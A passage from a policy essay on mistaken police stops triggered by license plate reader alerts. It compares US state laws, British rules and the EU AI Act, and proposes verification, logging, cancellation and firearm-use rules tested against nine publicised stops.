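Oregon law lets police use state and local lists only if they are updated often enough to be "accurate, relevant, timely and complete," but that condition does not extend to the FBI's NCIC database. An alert for a rental car that has been returned but is still listed there as stolen would therefore pass Oregon's check.

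### States that mainly regulate data

New Jersey relies on an order from its attorney general. *Updated Directive Regulating Use of Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Technology* (Platkin, 2022) requires officers to learn why a vehicle is on the list and then take whatever action is "appropriate in the circumstances." It does not expressly require anyone to compare the plate, and drivers cannot enforce it in court.

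The directive still appears to be in force. In its September 2026 bulletin *Automated License Plate Readers*, the MEL Safety Institute, the safety arm of an insurance pool for New Jersey towns, offered police a sample policy to help them comply with the directive. An insurer like this could ask for a plate check without waiting for the state.

In Minnesota, where police boxed in Joel Feder, the license plate reader law does not require officers to check a plate when they receive an alert. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated License Plate Readers* does require a public log of hits, a record of who used the data and an independent audit every two years. The state can suspend a department's use of readers for a pattern of serious violations.

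In *Independent Audit Report*, Lembcke (2026) confirmed that the police in Roseville, Minnesota (a different department from the one in California) logged their hits, deleted data on time and controlled access. The audit found no discrepancies under any of seven headings. But the law did not require the auditor to check whether any hit was right, so an outside audit like this one reveals little about false alerts.

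California's main law on license plate readers, Senate Bill 34, has applied since 2016. It requires written policies, audit logs, reasonable security and a chance for public comment, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury. The policies are meant to protect "privacy and civil liberties," according to a California State Assembly summary. They must also describe how the agency will keep its data accurate and correct errors, but the law lets each agency decide whether officers must check a plate before a stop.

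California's recent proposals have also focused on data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that would have limited how long police keep records and expanded state oversight. Abridged's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* reports that a bill requiring warrants for some searches failed in 2026. In October, three of the state's police groups proposed annual certification, state audits and a criminal offence for misuse, according to Putman's *Calif. law enforcement groups propose ALPR policy framework* (2026). That offence would not normally cover an officer who skips the plate check out of haste.

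| State | Duty before a stop | Consequence of a breach | What police must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Confirm the plate or vehicle, or find independent suspicion | Prosecutors cannot use the evidence | Stops, with the reason for the alert and the driver's race, age and gender |
| Washington | Match the photograph and check a database, or find independent suspicion | An injured person can sue; courts exclude evidence from a knowing breach | Matches that led to stops or arrests |
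| Oregon | Match the number, state and vehicle | The new right to sue is against vendors that misuse data | Alerts |
| New Hampshire | Match the photograph and check a list, or find independent suspicion | The state can seek a ban after repeated violations | Matches that found wanted vehicles, and outcomes including releases |
| New Jersey | Act as "appropriate in the circumstances" | Discipline for knowing violations | Significant violations and complaints |
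| Minnesota | None in the reader law | The state can suspend the readers | Hits, by category |
| California | None in Senate Bill 34 | People harmed by a knowing breach of the data rules can sue | Searches |

Washington's remedy is the most useful to an innocent driver because it lets an injured person recover damages and legal fees. The claim is under state law, so the federal doctrine of qualified immunity should not block it, although state defences might.

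Only New Hampshire comes close to counting mistaken stops. Virginia already collects the number of stops and the reasons for them. If it also collected the number of stopped vehicles that were not wanted, it would have for the whole state what Oak Park's committee worked out for one suburb. Virginia's legislators may soon have a chance to require this, since in November 2026 they appeared ready to tighten the law after a report on police misuse, according to *Virginia weighs tougher rules on license plate readers after police misuse* (Thompson, 2026).

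### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, to which police in England and Wales must have regard, covers plate readers. It was first issued in 2013, and its latest revision took effect in January 2022. Under the code, any list that cameras use for matching should be "accurate and kept up to date." Since 2018, data protection law has also required police to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. The Home Office's national standards for plate readers add rules on camera performance, access and retention. A breach of the code does not in itself make a police force liable, but a court can take it into account.

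Under British law, a uniformed officer may stop a vehicle on the road without suspecting the driver of anything, so the legal basis for a stop depends less on the alert than in the United States. An American state that copied the British rules would therefore have a better rule for maintaining the list, but would still have to decide what an officer must do before pulling a car over.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on logging and human oversight, but they probably do not cover an ordinary plate reader. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which in policing include remote face recognition and some tools that profile people or assess evidence. A number plate is not a biometric feature, and the Act does not list checking plates against stolen-car records as a high-risk use. A product that used plate data to profile drivers might count as high-risk.

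For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems can "disregard, override or reverse" the output and understand the danger of automation bias. For face recognition, the log must also identify the database, the image that produced the match and the people who verified it. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this rule for police where the rule would be disproportionate.

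These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council backed December 2, 2027, as the new date for this group of systems. American legislators could adopt the two-person rule for plate alerts without waiting to see how it works in Europe, since a dispatcher and an officer are usually already involved.

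### "Confirm" or "attempt to verify"

Los Angeles police policy requires officers to "attempt to verify records" before an investigative stop. An officer who queries a slow computer, gives up and orders the driver out at gunpoint has complied. Virginia law requires officers to "confirm," so the same officer could not lawfully base the stop on the alert there. An earlier draft of the Virginia law also used "attempt," and the change is a substantial improvement.

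Dirty plates, traffic and agencies that do not answer can prevent an officer from verifying an alert. These difficulties justify written exceptions for particular circumstances, but not a rule that officers need only "attempt" verification, which excuses them in every circumstance.

A workable rule would make one dispatcher responsible for each alert that police intend to act on, and require these steps in order:

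1. The dispatcher compares the photograph with the hot-list entry, including the number of characters, the issuing state and the type of vehicle.
2. While officers look for the car, the dispatcher gives the entering agency the full plate and description from the photograph and asks it to check its case file.
3. The officer who finds the car reads its plate and state aloud, without the dispatcher first repeating the listed number.
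4. The dispatcher enters what the officer read, then reports the result and the reason for the entry.
5. A stop may begin only after the dispatcher has said that every check is complete.

The second step improves on a routine confirmation, such as Roseville's, because the dispatcher asks whether the plate matches the one in the theft report. If Plymouth's police had asked that about 34 10 DTM, the agency would have had to check the report. The third step is meant to stop an officer from seeing the number he expects instead of the actual one. Naming one dispatcher also prevents confusion over who checked, which happened in Green's case.

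The rule must also cover checks that nobody can finish:

- If the plate, state or vehicle does not match, the alert is over. Police need a separate reason to make a stop.
- If the officer cannot read the plate, police may follow the car but not stop it.
- If the entering agency has not answered within ten minutes, police may make an ordinary traffic stop only when the theft report is less than a day old and everything else matches. Otherwise they keep watching or let the car go.
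- If someone's life is in immediate danger, a supervisor may allow a stop before the agency answers, but not before someone has read the plate. The supervisor records the reason.

The one-day limit is a judgement, not a figure from research. The record of a car stolen that morning is less likely to be outdated, because owners and rental companies have had little time to recover the car. A new record can still contain a mistake made when it was entered, as Feder found, so the exception applies only after the full comparison.

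### The Los Angeles log

Los Angeles police could not determine from a log with tens of thousands of entries how many innocent drivers they had stopped. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General traced the problem partly to the software's design. After an alert from an in-car camera, the Axon application offered the officer a list of outcomes such as "not stolen" and "arrest – felony." If the officer chose nothing, the application recorded "no action taken."

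The log stored a decision to ignore an alert in the same way as a missing answer, and 4,575 of the 5,911 plates, or 77%, had that entry. Some officers had presumably chosen to ignore the alert. Others might have checked the car and forgotten to record it, or made a stop that ended with an apology. Nobody could tell these cases apart later.

The application also accepted only one outcome, so an officer could not record both the stop and its result. An officer who held a family at gunpoint and then let them go could choose "not stolen," as could an officer who cleared a parked car from his computer.

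When several patrol cars responded to one incident, each could record its own version. The log contained 85 entries for arrests or criminal charges, but the inspector general's staff checked body-camera video and reports and found only 68 stops that led to arrests. They describe no such check for the 161 alerts on cars that were not stolen, so the stops that led to arrests got the most careful checking. Even after the review removed duplicates, its main categories add up to 6,323, which is 412 more than the number of plates.

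About 140 patrol cars also had roof-mounted cameras, whose software did not record what officers did after an alert. Some of those outcomes still reached the Axon log through the cars' in-car cameras, but if only the roof camera captured the plate, there was no recorded outcome to review.

The inspector general recommended a standard process for documenting stops that begin with an alert, which would fix much of the problem. But the department also needs to record alerts that officers checked and rejected, because records of stops alone would show how many stops were wrong but not how often the alerts were wrong.

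### What each entry needs

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| One event number shared by every camera and officer | Counts each incident once |
| The photograph and the plate as the software read it | Identifies misreads |
| The plate, state and vehicle as a person read them | Shows whether anyone checked the car |
| A copy of the hot-list entry, with its date, reason and entering agency | Preserves the error after someone corrects it |
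| The time, result and name of the person for each check | Shows which checks people skipped |
| Whether police stopped the car, who ordered it, how long it lasted and whether they drew guns or used handcuffs | Measures the harm |
| The race and age of the people stopped | Shows who bears the mistakes |
| The finding: wanted, misread, wrong when entered, outdated, wrong vehicle or unresolved | Counts false positives by cause |
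| When police reported an error and when the record changed | Shows how long a known error stayed active |

Oregon already requires anyone who adds a plate to a police hot list to record the purpose, their own name and the name of any colleague who asked for the entry. Brian Hofer could have used that information in his lawsuit.

A blank answer should count as "unresolved." A supervisor should have to resolve every stop by the end of the shift, and the department could follow up a random sample of the alerts that nobody acted on. In Los Angeles, one clerk could have called the entering agencies about 200 of the 4,575 in a few days, which would have given the share of outdated records to within about seven percentage points.

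The software cannot record all of this by itself. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury found that Flock's search logs identified the agency that ran a search but not an outside agency that later received the results. Similarly, a camera company can record that it sent an alert, but it cannot know that an officer then pointed a gun unless the officer enters it or a reviewer watches the video.

Privacy laws can require police to delete records that a good log would keep. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate reads within three minutes unless the alert leads to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identifies a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. A mistaken stop that ends in an apology may not fit any of these exceptions, so police might have to delete the best evidence of their error. Virginia and Washington generally allow 21 days. Virginia makes an exception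 for a civil lawsuit in progress, but few drivers would sue within three weeks.

Legislators could require police to keep the photograph and the log for three years whenever an alert leads to a stop, and to give the driver the event number in writing. Drivers would then know that a camera had been involved and which records to ask for. This need not undermine the limits on tracking, because even if Los Angeles had kept one photograph for every plate that set off an in-car alert, it would have kept only about one for every 36,000 reads.

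### Who can cancel an alert

Any officer or dispatcher who notices a mismatch should be able to end the response, whatever their rank. In Toledo, according to Brandon Upchurch's complaint, Officer Adrian Wilson read out the truck's real plate number. A dispatcher with the listed number in front of her could have heard the difference. A rule that a mismatch ends the response would have given her the authority to call off the backup officers before they aimed their guns.

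The agency that created a record should remain responsible for correcting it, because a distant department may not know the facts. A large agency can do this at any hour. In Los Angeles, civilian employees staff the police department's Vehicle Identification and Processing Unit day and night, adding the department's stolen-car records to the state list and removing them. Smaller agencies could share such a unit, since they already need someone to answer urgent confirmation requests.

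An agency that finds an error in another agency's record should be able to attach a dispute notice to it while waiting for that agency to respond. Every department that receives an alert from the record would see the notice and the reason for it, for example that Plymouth had found seven characters on a plate the record listed with five. Officers could not stop a car on the basis of a disputed record until the agency that entered it had rechecked its case file and named the person who did the recheck. They could still act on their own evidence.

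A careless or corrupt officer could use such a notice to shield a stolen car, so a second employee should have to approve it within an hour. The notice would also leave the theft record in place, so police would still have it if the dispute turned out to be wrong, though they would have lost some time.

Cancellations must reach plate readers faster than routine list updates do. Virginia and Washington generally require updates at least every 24 hours, which would have been too slow for Amber Newell, who passed a camera within minutes of leaving Milwaukee's tow lot. New Jersey requires plate readers to be able to receive updates in real time, so the technology is available. Police should also have to confirm that an alert is gone before they return a car, even if the owner has to wait a few more minutes.

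The dispatcher should radio a cancellation to officers already on the way. The officers in each patrol car should have to acknowledge it, and the dispatcher should keep calling any who have not. On screens, the word "cancelled" should replace the photograph, so that nobody misses it as the school principal in Baltimore County did. If officers have already begun the stop, they should have to lower their guns, remove any handcuffs and explain the mistake, unless they have found a separate reason to hold someone.

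### Testing the rules on nine stops

The first three rules in the table could prevent a stop. The last could only make it less dangerous.

| Stop | Compare the full plate, state and vehicle | Entering agency checks its file | Clear or dispute the record everywhere | No pointed guns on an alert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2009 | Prevents it | Only if told the plate on the car | No effect | Would have helped |
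| Hercules, 2018 | No effect | Only if the file showed the recovery | Probably prevents it | Would have helped |
| Aurora, 2020 | Prevents it | Probably prevents it | No effect | Would have helped |
| Richland County, 2023 | Prevents it | Only if told the plate's state | No effect | No drawn guns reported |
| Toledo, 2024 | Prevents it | Only if told the plate on the truck | No effect | Guns yes, police dog no |
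| Sherwood, 2026 | Prevents it | Only if told the plate on the car | No effect | Would have helped |
| Plymouth, 2026 | Prevents it | Only if told the full plate | No effect on the first stop | Guns stayed holstered |
| Nebraska, 2026 | Prevents it | Only if told the full plate | Prevents it | No drawn guns reported |
| Brookfield, 2026 | Doubtful | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect, since the alert linked the car to an armed suspect |
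| **Usual delay** | Seconds, or minutes in traffic | Ten minutes or more | None at the stop | None |
| **Cars police could miss** | Some lost in traffic, some with swapped plates | Some that drive off during the wait | Some that police dispute by mistake | Few, if any |

Comparing the whole plate, the state and the vehicle would have prevented seven of the nine stops and is also the fastest check. But these cases became public, often because the mistake was easy to see. This check alone would not have caught the 161 false alerts in Los Angeles or the bad records behind Oak Park's mistaken stops.

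The call to the entering agency has the biggest drawback, because a stolen car may get away while police wait for an answer. If, for illustration, one in ten of Los Angeles's 337 recovered cars had got away like this, police would have lost about 34 cars in two months, at least until another camera detected them. The calls might also have cleared a large share of the 161 cars that were not stolen, but only where the agency's own file was up to date. That seems a good trade for ordinary car theft, but it would be a bad one if an abducted child were in the car, which is why there is an exception when a life is in danger.

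### Guns drawn on an alert alone

A stolen-car alert does not identify the driver, even when it is correct. The driver might be the thief, someone who bought the car without knowing it was stolen, or the owner of a car that police have already recovered. If nobody has checked the alert, officers may also stop the wrong car. An officer who shoots by mistake cannot undo it, which makes that error far more serious than the delay and indignity of a mistaken traffic stop.

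A sensible rule would tie officers' use of their guns to the strength of the evidence. On an unchecked alert, officers would keep their guns holstered. Once a dispatcher had confirmed the theft, they could draw their guns but would keep them pointed down. They could point a gun at someone only for a specific reason, such as an entry that names an armed suspect, a violent crime shortly before, an attempt to flee or the sight of a weapon. This is close to what the Ninth Circuit already expects. Los Angeles already has a code that would suit such a rule. Its officers must broadcast the code when a plate is linked to people or vehicles considered armed and dangerous, and the broadcast generally leads to high-risk tactics.

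Police can reasonably reply that an officer cannot see into a car with tinted windows, and that a person who has decided to shoot can do it faster than anyone can respond. Some drivers of stolen cars resist. Of the nine pursuits that followed alerts in Los Angeles, one ended in a collision and another with officers forcing the suspect to the ground. All nine ended with the suspects in custody, but officers could not have known the outcome when they switched on their lights.

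Research on reaction times supports the worry about aiming first more than the tactic itself. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (2011), by J. Pete Blair and colleagues, found that officers who already had their guns aimed at an armed suspect generally fired no sooner than the suspect did. Aiming first gave them little protection, and distance and cover may matter more. In a later simulator experiment, Paul Taylor found that officers who started with the muzzle lowered made fewer mistaken shootings and took only slightly longer to fire at a real threat. Simulators cannot reproduce the fear of a real stop, but if the delay is that small, keeping the gun down is a reasonable default.

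Officers would still need room for judgement. A rule that punished anyone who drew a gun too early might make some hesitate when a driver reached for a weapon. Supervisors could instead review every stop in which an officer pointed a gun, using the times in the log to check what the officer knew at that moment. If the officer had no information beyond the alert, pointing the gun would have broken the rule even if the car turned out to be stolen.
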